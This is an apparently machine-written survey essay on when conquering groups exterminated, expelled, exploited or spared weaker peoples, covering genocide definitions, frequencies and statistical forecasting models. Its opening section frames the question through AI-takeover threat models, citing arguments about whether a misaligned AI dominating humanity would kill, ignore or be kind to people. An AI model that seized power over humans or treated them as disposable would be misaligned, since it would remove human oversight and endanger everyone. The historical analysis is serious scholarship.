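# Historical conditions under which dominant groups spared or destroyed weaker populations

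## What a dominant group can do with a weaker one

A dominant group is one that can impose its will on a weaker one by force, whether it is a state, an army or a body of settlers. Some dominant groups exterminated the weaker population. Others drove it off its land, taxed it, married into it, confined it, ignored it or, occasionally, paid to rebuild its cities. Scholars of genocide and empire have tried to explain these differences by how useful the weaker people's labour was, who wanted their land, how much of a threat they posed, whether the stronger side counted them as part of its community, and whether anyone on that side would make sacrifices to protect them.

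People who study the risks of advanced AI have taken up this question because some of them expect machines to one day dominate humans as conquerors once dominated other peoples. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century to argue that a small force can take over a large society with only a modest edge in technology and cunning. Opinions differ widely on what the winner then does with everyone else. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, holds that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them, for their resources and because they might build a rival AI. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* argues nearly the opposite, that an artificial general intelligence with its own goals would more probably cooperate with humans or keep out of their way. According to *What are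 the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AIs will be somewhat kind to people, as people are somewhat kind to animals. All of these arguments rely on some view of how the strong treat the weak, and human history is the longest record of that available.

### Seven outcomes

The treatment of a weaker people can take seven broad forms.

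- Extermination. The Yuki of northern California fell from perhaps 12,000 to 300 at most in about a decade after settlers invaded their land in the 1850s, as Adhikari (2014), in *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, reports. One stock manager recruited a posse of men prepared to kill every Yuki they met.
- Expulsion. The United States forced the Cherokee out of the Southeast in the 1830s and sent them west of the Mississippi.
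- Exploitation, meaning that the dominant group keeps a population alive for its labour or taxes. The Spanish did this with the peoples of the Aztec and Inca empires.
- Absorption. Herding peoples of southern Africa such as the Khoikhoi sometimes took the hunter-gatherers whose land they entered into their own communities.
- Containment. Canada kept the Plains Indians on reserves and shut them out of mainstream society by law.
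- Being left alone. India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants live without contact with the state that claims them.
- Restoration. The Allies occupied Japan in 1945 and gave it back its sovereignty in 1952, with an elected government in office.

The same people often went through several of these outcomes in turn. By 1830 the Cherokee had a constitutional government, cotton gins, mills and a newspaper in two languages, but Congress voted for removal anyway. President Andrew Jackson called the Indian Removal Act the "happy consummation" of a policy nearly thirty years old, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural*. Thousands of Cherokee died on the Trail of Tears under Jackson's successor, Martin Van Buren. In the west, their leaders kept defending the political power that earlier treaties had promised them. *The Cherokee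 Nation* follows that struggle up to 1907, when the new state of Oklahoma absorbed their territory. Expulsion, self-government on assigned land, and absorption took about seventy years, so a historian whose account ends in 1840 will classify the Cherokee case differently from one whose account ends in 1910.

A weaker group could also suffer several of these outcomes at once. The ancient biographer Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul, between 58 and 50 BCE, killed a million people and enslaved another million. *Caesar's Gallic Genocide* calls these numbers "miraculously balanced", and they are unreliable, but the combination of killing and enslavement is fairly typical. Adhikari finds that the survivors of frontier genocides usually ended up in forced labour or utter destitution.

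### What counts as genocide

The United Nations' 1948 *Genocide Convention* defines genocide as any of five kinds of act committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The last is a kind of forced absorption, which a state can commit without killing anybody.

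The political scientist Barbara Harff needed a definition she could apply to a list of cases, and in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) she finds four faults in the Convention's definition. She objects that it excludes groups defined by their politics, which were dropped after the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included them. The phrase "mental harm" is so broad that it covers peoples who have lost their cohesion through social and economic change rather than attack. Intent is hard to establish from outside, since few perpetrators announce it as plainly as the Hutu extremists in Rwanda did when they called Tutsis vermin. And the definition does not account for rebels and militias, who can also set out to destroy a people.

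Harff therefore uses two categories, genocide and politicide. Both are sustained policies by which a governing elite or its agents, or either side in a civil war, intend to destroy a group in whole or in part. Perpetrators of genocide choose their victims mainly by communal identity, such as ethnicity or religion, while perpetrators of politicide choose them mainly for opposing those in power. The number of deaths is not part of the definition. Harff classes the killing of about 900 Baha'is, members of a religious minority, in Khomeini's Iran as genocide, but leaves out the 1982 massacres of Palestinians in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps because they were isolated events. The shortest episode on her list, Rwanda's, lasted about 100 days.

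Adhikari, a historian at the University of Cape Town, defines genocide much more strictly, as the intentional physical destruction of an entire social group, or of so much of it that the group can no longer reproduce itself biologically or culturally. He studies conflicts between hunter-gatherers and commercial ranchers on colonial frontiers, and argues that even by this definition they ended in genocide strikingly often.

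Forecasters tend to prefer a broader category than genocide. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs, counts a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions cause the deaths of at least 1,000 noncombatants in its own country within a year, and the killers appear to have seen their victims as belonging to a particular group. Starvation, forced labour and forced relocation count if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death to follow, which would probably include the Cherokee removal. The project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that it chose this category partly because there are too few genocides to train a model well. The forecasters also want to avoid the political disputes that the word genocide starts. The category is less useful for studying dominant groups in general, because it covers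 only violence within countries and so excludes the killing of civilians by an invading foreign army, such as Caesar's in Gaul.

The Anfal campaign of the late 1980s, in which Saddam Hussein's government killed Kurds in northern Iraq, shows most clearly how much the choice of definition matters. Harff puts the death toll at 180,000 for an episode she dates from 1988 to 1991. The campaign is commonly called a genocide, but Harff calls it a politicide because many Kurds served in the Iraqi bureaucracy and army, and some belonged to the ruling Baath Party, while the campaign struck the mainly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties. The table compares it with the much smaller killing of the Baha'is. Harff's entries are her own verdicts on these cases; the others come from applying the wording of each definition.

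| Definition | Anfal campaign, Iraq | Baha'is, Iran |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Genocide, if the state meant to destroy Kurds as an ethnic group, even in part | Genocide, if the state meant to destroy the religious group, even in part |
| Harff | Politicide | Genocide |
| Adhikari | Not genocide, since the Kurds survived as a people | Not genocide, since the community survived |
| Early Warning Project | Mass killing | Below the threshold of 1,000 deaths |

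Depending on the definition, a killing of 900 people can count as genocide while a killing of 180,000 does not. Totals from different authors therefore cannot be compared directly, and a claim that genocide is rare or common means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Motives and restraints

In *Why Not Kill Them All?* (2010), the sociologist Chirot and the psychologist McCauley start from the observation that genocide is much rarer than the imbalance of power that makes it possible. They ask why some groups decide to kill and why most groups that could do so don't. They look for the killers' reasons, even when those reasons are appalling. The Ottoman leaders who ordered the genocide of the Armenians believed that the Armenians threatened the empire's survival. In their account, that belief explains what the leaders did, whether or not the threat was real.

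They find four main motives. One is convenience, when a powerful group thinks the most efficient way to get what it wants is to eliminate whoever is in the way. This can lead to removal as easily as to slaughter, though large-scale removals have always brought massive death rates too. The Cherokee are one of their borderline cases, because most of the victims died of hardship, famine and disease rather than execution.

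Revenge can make a conflict just as murderous, or more so. After the Eburones, a Germanic tribe, ambushed his troops, Caesar wrote that he wanted their very stock and name destroyed. A group driven by fear instead expects surviving enemies to strike back later, so leaving anyone alive seems reckless.

They consider fear of pollution the most intractable motive. This is the conviction that another group contaminates the world so badly that normal life is impossible while that group exists. Hitler believed this about Jews, and the Khmer Rouge believed it about the Vietnamese and about Cambodians whom they thought infected by Vietnamese ideas. Because the victims' offence is their existence, they cannot save themselves by surrendering or by offering the land or labour that a dominant group moved by convenience might accept.

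The motives combine. In *Dark Impulses or Rational Calculation?*, Howard Adelman, a critic of the book, cites its treatment of the Herero of South West Africa as a case where convenience, revenge and fear of retaliation all drove the German killing.

Chirot and McCauley describe a number of restraints on these motives, many of them very old. The plainest is that a war of annihilation is expensive and dangerous for the side that starts it. Exogamy, the custom of marrying outside one's own group, turns enemies into in-laws. Codes of honour limit whom a warrior may kill and when. Exchange gives each side a reason to want the other alive. They count both ordinary commerce and the potlatch, the competitive gift-giving feast of North America's Pacific Northwest, as exchange. They also stress moral teaching and doubt. People who are unsure of their own judgement of others are harder to recruit for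 a final solution. For modern states they add individual rights, local autonomy, truth and reconciliation commissions, and associations that bring members of different groups together. They don't claim that any one of these is enough.

Reviewers have doubted how far the restraints explain the rarity of genocide. Shaw (2007), in *Review of Chirot and McCauley, Why Not Kill Them All?*, thinks the book gains a great deal by setting genocides beside ordinary wars, which most of the field leaves out, although he notes that its motives largely fill out an earlier typology by Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn. But he also points out that war is classically a contest between armed organisations, so the idea of treating the other side's civilians as enemies need not arise. Where it doesn't, codes of honour and intermarriage do not explain the civilians' survival. This seems right, and it means a people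 may have lived either because something held the conqueror back or because the conqueror never had a reason to kill them. Adelman is harsher. He objects to comparing very different societies under one label, finds too little about war as the setting for genocide, and dismisses the argument from intermarriage as a tautology. He also says the book never shows how perpetrators go from seeing a group as alien to seeing it as a mortal threat. That last gap is real, since many dominant groups have despised a people for centuries without trying to wipe it out.

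Still, the four motives are a usable guide to particular cases. Convenience depends on how what a people yields alive compares with the land, food or effort that the dominant group gives up by letting it live. Adhikari relates that in Queensland in the early 1880s the Norwegian ethnographer Carl Lumholtz heard colonists say that Aboriginal people were "unwilling to work" and "hence they are not fit to live". These colonists belonged to a ranching economy that needed enormous pastures and few workers. Subsistence herders in southern Africa, who wanted less land and had no large market to supply, killed foragers too, but they also took them in as clients. So judging convenience means considering the value of labour and the demand for land together.

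Revenge and fear arise when the dominant group is threatened or believes it is, and the weaker group doesn't need much strength to provoke them. Adhikari describes frontier ranchers as thinly scattered, often deep in debt, and at risk of ruin from a few raids on their herds. This made them quick to strike first at bands of foragers who could never have defeated the colony. Fear of pollution depends instead on who counts as a member of the community and who can be cast out of it.

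None of the four motives accounts for restoration, and the restraints don't protect everyone. The prospect of losses in war, marriage and trade protect peoples who can fight, or who have spouses or goods to offer. A people with none of these has to rely on the dominant group's codes and conscience. Welch (2007), in a review also titled *Why Not Kill Them All?*, reduces the book's final answer to the assertion that we should not kill them because they are like us. That answer helps the weakest peoples only if somebody in the dominant group believes it strongly enough to provide for their upkeep, or to make others do so.

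## How often the weaker side was destroyed

Chirot and McCauley claim that genocide is much rarer than the imbalances of power that make it possible. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of all the occasions when one group could have destroyed another. Researchers have counted narrower sets of cases, such as civil wars since 1960, captured Greek cities and clans in New Guinea. The frequencies they report range from about one in a hundred to more than half, and they vary mostly because the researchers define destruction differently.

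### Wars since 1960

Using existing datasets on wars and the killing of civilians in them, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) found in *Strategic Mass Killings* that mass killings occurred in 50 of the 152 civil wars fought between 1960 and 2000, or 33 percent, and in none of the 23 interstate wars. They write that the usual threshold for a mass killing is 50,000 civilian deaths. That is fifty times the Early Warning Project's threshold, so a lower threshold would probably raise the share above a third.

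The absence of mass killings in the 23 interstate wars does not show that the risk was negligible. If each war had carried an independent 12 percent risk, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases. The result also depends on the period chosen. The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 involved mass killing, although the three economists note that it had many features of a civil war, and Germany's invasions of Poland and the Soviet Union killed millions of civilians. The economists explain the difference between domestic conflicts and interstate wars with a formal model, in which killing part of a rival group at home increases the killers' share of the state's revenue, while two countries have no common budget to fight over.

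A mass killing can also leave most of the victims' group alive. For Darfur, in western Sudan, Esteban and colleagues cite estimates of 70,000 to 400,000 dead and 1.8 million displaced after 2003, in a region of about 6.5 million people. By these estimates, between 1 and 6 percent of the region's population died and 28 percent lost their homes. The proportions were certainly higher among the groups the militias targeted, but expulsion was still much more common than death.

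A count of wars misses governments that killed civilians without facing a rebellion, as Stalin's did in the Soviet Union. Counting deaths instead includes those cases, but the totals differ widely. One estimate cited by economists attributes 109.7 million deaths to conflict in the twentieth century, of which 60 percent, or about 66 million, were civilian. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million civilians between 1900 and 1987. Much of the gap depends on which deaths count as intended.

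### Captured Greek cities

Ancient Greece, unlike modern history, offers a large number of small states whose fates historians have catalogued one by one. The inventory that Mogens Herman Hansen and Thomas Heine Nielsen edited in 2004 lists 1,035 city-states. The historian Josiah Ober estimated that each had about a one in three chance of being destroyed at some point. He counted as destruction the sack of a city-state's centre or the extermination, enslavement or forced resettlement of its whole people. Fachard and Harris, in *The Destruction of Cities in the Ancient Greek World*, apply his figure to the years from 600 to 300 BCE. Spread evenly over those three centuries, this is a risk of about 3 percent per 25-year generation.

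A city captured after fighting to the end faced far worse odds. *Massacre in Magna Graecia* (Schwartz 2026) cites Pierre Ducrey's count of 100 cities captured after all-out resistance. The victors enslaved the population of 59, though in 25 of those 59 they killed the men and enslaved only the women and children. A longer table by W. K. Pritchett lists 101 enslavements and 46 massacres, but Schwartz shows that it is much less usable because Pritchett never defined his criteria, mixed captured soldiers with the inhabitants of captured cities, and included some massacres that were planned but never carried out.

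Enslaving a population also killed some of it. Translators usually render the Greek word for this, *andrapodismos*, as selling a people into slavery. Gaca (2010), in *The Andrapodizing of War Captives in Greek Historical Memory*, argues that soldiers mainly carried off young women and children old enough to walk, and abandoned the other inhabitants as rejects. A count of enslaved cities therefore leaves out an unknown number of deaths among the old and the very young.

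Victors rarely killed an entire population. Hansen named three cases: Samos around 517 BCE, Sybaris in 510 and Olynthos in 479. Schwartz rejects Sybaris. Its army was slaughtered in battle, but no ancient source describes a massacre of the townspeople, and Herodotus mentions Sybarites living in two other towns sixteen years later. Sybaris also issued coins jointly with Kroton, the city that had defeated it. Schwartz counts as certain Samos, Olynthos, several settlements in Bithynia in 416, and Selinous in 409. If Ober's estimate of about 345 destroyed Greek cities is right, the three Greek cities on Schwartz's list make up roughly 1 percent of them.

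None of Schwartz's cases involved one Greek city exterminating another, although Greek cities fought each other constantly and often enslaved the losers. A Persian commander ordered the massacre at Samos against his king's instructions, and another Persian had the people of Olynthos slaughtered beside a lake. Carthage destroyed Selinous. Greeks massacred Bithynians, who were not Greek.

Fachard and Harris suspect that even Ober's one in three overstates the destruction, because ancient writers exaggerated disasters for effect, people often left before the enemy arrived, and many cities recovered within a generation or two. The city-by-city tables in *The Destruction and Survival of Cities* (Fachard, Pernet and colleagues, 2021) support this view for a number of places. Thebes enslaved the people of Koroneia in 346 BCE, but an inscription records citizens of the city again about ten years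 later. Roman troops enslaved its people again in 171 BCE, and the Roman Senate reinstated them the next year. Haliartos, however, never recovered after the Romans sold 2,500 of its people in 171 BCE and gave its land to Athens.

The recovery of a city doesn't prove that its people recovered, however. The Persians massacred the people of Olynthos in 479 BC and gave the city to new settlers, and it was flourishing when Philip II of Macedon destroyed it in 348 BC. An archaeologist looking only at the houses could easily conclude that the original population had survived.

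### Clans in New Guinea

In New Guinea, by contrast, the group usually disappeared while most of its members lived. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson compiled ethnographers' records of clan warfare there. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that they found between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 percent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) cites the same study for a rate of 10 percent. Both summaries are second-hand, but even 10 percent is about three times the rate that Ober's estimate implies for Greek cities. Within three centuries, 72 percent of clans would disappear at a rate of 10 percent a generation, and 89 percent at 16.7 percent.

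These clans typically went extinct when they lost a war to a neighbour and their members scattered to join other clans where they had relatives. The victors seldom killed everyone, but the fighting was still deadly. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands, where 18 percent of clans vanished per generation, one ethnographer estimated that 35 percent of men died from causes related to war.

Larger groups lasted much longer. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that whole language groups rarely destroyed one another. He attributes this to the mountains and dense forest, which kept warfare local. A clan's refugees also stayed among people who spoke their language and were often their in-laws. A people overrun by strangers from another continent had no comparable refuge, so the New Guinea rates are a poor guide to how many would survive such a conquest.

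### Replacement in ancient DNA

For periods without written records, geneticists can measure how much of a region's ancestry changed. Zhang and Mace review several dramatic cases. People associated with Bell Beaker pottery arrived in Britain more than 4,000 years ago and replaced about 90 percent of its gene pool within a few hundred years. In Malawi, farmers of western African origin replaced the earlier foragers almost completely. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft and colleagues, 2024) reports two such replacements in Denmark. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, and about a thousand years later people with ancestry from the eastern steppe displaced the farmers.

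None of this shows that the newcomers killed anyone. If they grew from a tenth of the population to nine tenths in 300 years without mixing with the locals, they could have done so without violence by raising about 44 percent more surviving children per generation than the locals did. That is a big advantage to keep up for twelve generations, but disease could have supplied a good part of it. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm et al., 2024) reports plague in at least 17 percent of the 108 Scandinavians sampled. Massacre is also possible, and genomes alone can't settle the matter.

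Other regions had gentler outcomes. In South-East Asia, local populations mixed with several waves of migrants without being replaced, and in Scandinavia foragers lived near farmers for up to 40 generations with little or no mixing. Sometimes men and women fared differently. The Gauchos of southern Brazil descend mostly from Spanish men in the male line, and mainly from the Guaraní and the Charrua, who no longer exist as a people, in the female line. A practice like the Greek one of killing men and keeping women would leave this genetic pattern, but so would unequal access to wives.

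### The Americas after 1492

The collapse of the American population after Columbus is probably the largest destruction of weaker peoples on record, and much of it was not deliberate. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) combines 119 regional estimates into a starting population of 60.5 million. It puts the decline over the next century at about 90 percent and attributes it to epidemics. The starting figure remains in dispute. Twentieth-century scholars proposed totals from about 8 million to more than 100 million, and a higher starting population implies more deaths.

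No one can reliably divide the continent's population loss into percentages for disease, forced labour and killing, because each made the others worse. Overworked and hungry people die more easily of measles, and people who run from slave raiders leave their crops behind. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, uses this point against the older view that peoples without immunity would have collapsed whatever the Europeans did. Europe recovered from the Black Death over several generations, whereas Native Americans had to recover from their epidemics while newcomers were taking their land and labour.

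Single regions allow firmer answers. On Hispaniola, the first island the Spanish settled, there is no record of smallpox before late 1518. Massimo Livi-Bacci's *Return to Hispaniola* (2003) estimated that the island had 200,000 to 300,000 people in 1492, and a Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000. Livi-Bacci attributed the decline to forced labour in the gold mines and the break-up of families and villages. But *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes et al., 2021) inferred from ancient DNA that Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together had only a few tens of thousands of inhabitants before contact. If this is right, the loss before smallpox was far smaller than Livi-Bacci believed, and the strongest case for forced labour as the main killer is much weaker.

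In central Mexico, disease clearly killed more people than violence did. Great epidemics struck in 1520, 1545 and 1576, and the Spanish wanted the inhabitants alive to pay tribute. California under American rule was more violent. Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, and he documents between 9,492 and 16,094 killings by non-Indians up to 1873. Those killings equal 8 to 13 percent of the decline. This is a minimum, since many killings went unrecorded, and it leaves out people who starved after settlers drove them from their food.

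### Peoples missing from the counts

Some destroyed peoples have left no evidence at all. Fachard and Harris quote the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass, who warned that attackers could slaughter a whole population and leave nothing for an excavator to find. Surviving languages give faint hints of lost peoples. Basque has no known living relatives, and Zhang and Mace suggest that such isolates may be what remains of larger families that died out. They also cite estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 languages before the spread of agriculture, against about 6,000 today. But these figures only measure the loss of languages, and many descendants of people who spoke the lost ones now speak another language.

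Small peoples can disappear without entering any dataset, even when outsiders see it happen. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, many thousands of immigrants moved in among the Casiguran Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. The Agta suffered deforestation, new diseases, land-grabbing, kidnappings and some murders. A third of their women of reproductive age married outsiders, and another third left to find paid work. The communities that ethnographers had studied no longer exist. The civil war tally covers these decades but could not have recorded this loss.

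Absolute thresholds make the problem worse. If settlers had killed all of California's 12,000 or so Yuki, the deaths would not have counted as a mass killing under a threshold of 50,000. The peoples destroyed on frontiers were usually about this size or smaller, so the modern figures are least informative about the cases where the imbalance of power was greatest.

The table puts the usable frequencies side by side.

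| Cases | Outcome counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Civil wars, 1960–2000 | Mass killing | 33% of wars |
| Interstate wars, 1960–2000 | Mass killing | 0 of 23 wars; a true rate of up to about 12% is possible |
| Greek city-states, 600–300 BCE | Sack of the city, or killing, enslavement or removal of its people | About 33% over the period, or 3% per 25 years |
| Greek cities captured after all-out resistance | Enslavement of the population | 59%, including 25% in which the victors killed the men |
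| Greek cities that suffered destruction | Killing of the whole population | About 1% |
| New Guinea clans | End of the clan, with many survivors joining others | 1.6% to 31.3% per 25 years |

The 1 percent from Greece is the only rate here for the killing of an entire people that has a real denominator, and it is based on three cities. Losing independence, home or freedom was many times more common. No comparable rate exists for colonial frontiers because nobody has listed all the small peoples whom settlers met, but Adhikari's work on ranching frontiers suggests it would be well above the Greek rate.

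## What predicts genocide in modern states

To explain why one ruler killed a weaker population while another in much the same position let it live, researchers need more than the frequency of destruction. They need the same facts about cases with each outcome, and only modern states provide enough such cases for statistics. The best-known statistical study is Harff's from 2003, which the CIA commissioned after President Clinton called for early warning of genocide.

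### Harff's comparison of crises

Modern genocides almost never begin in a country at peace. Of the 37 genocides and politicides that Harff lists as beginning between 1955 and 1998, 36 started during or soon after an internal war or the collapse of a regime. The other was Syria's killing of Muslim Brotherhood supporters in 1981 and 1982, a response to a rebellion too small for her dataset of wars. She therefore asked what distinguishes the crises that lead to genocide. Her sample is 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them (28 percent).

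Harff borrowed the case-control design from epidemiology. Following healthy people until a few develop a rare disease would take years, so epidemiologists start with patients and compare them with similar people who stayed well. Harff compared the 35 crises that led to genocide, as they stood a year before the killing began, with the 91 that did not. She then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raised the odds of genocide with the other factors held constant.

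The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 would raise odds of 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33 percent rather than 40.

| Factor | Comparison | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval | More against less war and regime crisis in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | .05 |
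| Prior genocide | At least one since 1955 against none | 3.39 | .09 |
| Exclusionary ideology | Ruling elite holds one against does not | 2.55 | .07 |
| Autocracy | Autocracy against full or partial democracy | 3.50 | .03 |
| Minority elite | Rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority against rulers who represent most or all groups | 2.56 | .09 |
| Low trade openness | Exports and imports a smaller against a larger share of the economy | 2.58 | below .01 |

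The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually want it at .05 or lower, so the evidence for prior genocide, ideology and minority rule was weak from the start. Upheaval and trade vary by degree, so their odds ratios compare a country at the 75th percentile of the cases with one at the 25th.

Harff defined exclusionary ideology broadly, as any ruling belief that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating some category of people. The definition covered apartheid South Africa and Baathist Iraq, but also East Germany throughout its history, South Korea's anticommunist governments until the 1980s, and Turkey, which excluded religious movements from politics. Most of these governments never came near genocide, and a narrower definition might have produced a higher odds ratio.

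Harff estimated that a country in crisis with none of the six factors had a .028 probability of genocide. Autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.50, from about .029 to about .10, which corresponds to a probability of about .09. Autocracy alone therefore increases the probability by about .06. Harff gives the increase as .090, but that is the resulting probability.

Autocracy matters much more in a country that is already at risk. Harff gives a probability of .11 for a country with high past upheaval and low trade, as India and Colombia had in 2001. If such a country were also an autocracy, its probability would be .30, an increase of .19. The odds ratios for all six factors multiply to about 340, which raises the odds from .029 to nearly 10, or a probability of about .90 (95 percent confidence interval .66 to .98). Iraq was the only country with all six factors in 2001 after the Taliban lost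 power in Afghanistan.

Harff treated any probability of at least .25 as a warning. By that rule, the model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides (74 percent) and 66 of the 91 other crises (73 percent). It also raised 25 false alarms, which were nearly half of its 51 warnings.

She argues that five of the nine missed genocides were problems of timing and that the true accuracy is closer to 89 percent. Chile, for example, counts as a democracy because the data describe the year before Pinochet's coup. This adjustment seems generous, since an analyst in 1972 would have had the same data and missed Chile too.

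The model also missed Sri Lanka in 1989, where a democratic government did the killing. The JVP, a Marxist movement among the Sinhalese majority, was close to military victory and had refused to negotiate. That July the government allowed the army to act as it saw fit, and death squads killed young men across the poor rural districts that supported the movement. Harff estimates that 13,000 to 30,000 people died. By January 1990 the squads had destroyed the JVP's leadership, and the killings stopped.

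Neither a country's ethnic diversity nor its poverty, which Harff measured by infant mortality, helped predict genocide in her tests. Discrimination against minorities had only a weak effect that could easily have been chance. Poverty and discrimination help explain why civil wars break out, but once a war had begun, they did little to predict whether it would turn genocidal.

### Hazlett's corrections

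Hazlett points out in *New Lessons Learned?* that Harff's model mixes two forecasts. One is whether genocide will occur at any point in a crisis, which an analyst would predict from conditions at the crisis's start. The other is the risk of genocide in the coming year, which an analyst would estimate by comparing the years just before genocides with all other crisis years. For the crises that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing, which could be long after the crisis began, while for the other 91 she used data from around the start. So the model never had to distinguish the year before a genocide from a quieter year earlier in the same crisis.

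Genocide began in 28 percent of the observations in Harff's regression, but in fewer than 3.5 percent of the years of crisis. Reading her probabilities as the risk of genocide in the next year therefore overestimates it about eightfold.

Hazlett re-estimated the model with data from the year before each crisis began, which left 124 crises and 33 genocides. Two of the six factors, prior genocide and minority rule, were no longer statistically significant predictors. The odds ratio fell from 3.39 to about 1.8 for prior genocide and from 2.56 to about 1.6 for minority rule. Exclusionary ideology, autocracy and low trade predicted genocide about as well as before or better. A model with only those three factors and past upheaval flagged 27 of the 33 genocides, and 55 percent of its warnings were correct.

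In the data, a past genocide doesn't predict another. Hazlett's explanation is that the records begin in 1955, so a country that came through an earlier crisis without genocide gets the same score as one that had no earlier crisis. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the idea that killers form a habit.

Hazlett also disputes two of the published odds ratios. He is right that the one for autocracy should be 3.40, as another table in Harff's article shows, but wrong that the one for upheaval should be 1.05 instead of 1.70. The odds ratio for upheaval is 1.05 for a one-point increase on a scale from 0 to 46, and 1.70 for an increase of about 11 points.

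His own model treats genocide as a weapon that certain governments use when challengers threaten them. This fits Harff's data, where he counts 25 of the 35 cases as politicide alone. He adds measures of whether the crisis began with a war, how strong the state was, how large its army was and how far institutions limited its leader. The model was trained on most of the cases and tested on the rest. It predicted 76 percent of genocides, and 62 percent of its genocide predictions were correct. The figures for the corrected version of Harff's model were 73 and 54 percent.

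Stronger states, measured by their iron and steel production, were less likely to commit genocide. Hazlett thinks weak governments turn on civilians because they can't defeat rebels any other way. In 2003, the Sudanese government armed local militias in Darfur and paid them with salaries and land, a policy that the Sudan specialist Alex de Waal called "counter-insurgency on the cheap". Larger armies were associated with more genocide where leaders faced few limits on their power, and with less where they faced real limits. With nine predictors and only 33 genocides, though, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

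Hazlett then modeled the risk in a single year. His model identified 56 percent of genocides, but only 21 percent of its warnings were followed by a genocide within the year. Autocracy no longer helped predict genocide, since it was associated with whether a crisis would ever lead to one but not with when. Exclusionary ideology was still predictive, raising the yearly risk from about 0.8 to 2.1 percent.

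He also found that the yearly risk during a crisis had fallen from about 3 percent in the mid-1970s to under 0.5 percent in the 2000s, which none of his other variables explained. His data ended in 2009, and the decline looks less secure now. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflict, found that massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher pushed deliberate violence against civilians in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide, according to *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026). This is a different measure from his, since the number of people killed can rise while new genocides stay rare, but the recent figures give no reason to assume that the danger has passed.

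### Regime type and trade

Autocracy and low trade are the most reliable predictors in this work, apart from ideology, and neither is simple to interpret.

Harff argues that democracy lowers the risk of genocide because courts and legislatures restrain leaders, most democracies protect minority rights, and elections tend to keep extremists out of high office. Full democracies also rarely fall into the crises that precede genocide. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, fall into them more often than autocracies do, so the odds ratio for autocracy understates how dangerous a partial democracy can be. Hazlett estimated the risk for each type separately. In the simpler version of his model, the odds of genocide were about 13 times as high in autocracies as in democracies, and about 6 times as high in partial democracies. The danger in partial democracies fits awkwardly with Rummel's thesis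 that killing grows with unchecked power, since their rulers have less power than autocrats. Hazlett suggests that these rulers can ignore much of the population and have more reason to fear losing office.

The link between trade and genocide is even harder to interpret. Harff suggests that leaders of isolated countries expect to get away with mass murder, and that openness to trade reflects an elite's willingness to follow the law. Hazlett adds that openness could also indicate how much a government would lose through sanctions, or simply how productive the economy is. When Harff replaced trade with membership in international organisations, membership had no effect, which is evidence against the idea that diplomatic ties alone protect people.

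On any of these readings, the trade is with foreigners, whereas in the exchange that Chirot and McCauley describe, each side wants the other alive because of what it supplies. A government could earn a lot from exports and still have no economic use for the people it was killing. If trade openness protects them, it is probably because someone abroad objects to the killing and can impose economic costs on the government.

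Burma shows that this statistical tendency is an unreliable guide to a particular country, though one case can't refute it. In 2001 Harff found five of the six risk factors there and named the Muslims of the Arakan region among the possible victims, but she expected foreign investment to keep narrowing the rulers' options. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), a state-led mass killing of the Rohingya, the Muslims of that region, has been under way since 2016.

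### Forecasts and what happened next

A model can fit the past closely by picking up coincidences, so a better test is to publish a forecast and compare it with what happens. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher did this with their Atrocity Forecasting Project's list for 2011 to 2015. Unlike Harff, they scored the risk in 142 countries whether or not those countries were in crisis. This is much harder, because a new genocide or politicide begins in only about 0.5 percent of country-years. They used 19 predictors, including elections and wars in neighbouring countries, and named the 15 countries most at risk.

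Two genocides or politicides began in those five years, according to the dataset used to train the model. The list ranked the Central African Republic first but missed Iraq. A success rate of 50 percent means very little with only two events, so the project also checked its list against looser signs of danger. The list included 4 of the 9 countries where the campaign group Genocide Watch judged that extermination had begun, and 5 of the 13 that drew warnings from the United Nations' advisers on genocide. The article's main results mistakenly omit Burundi and give the second figure as 4.

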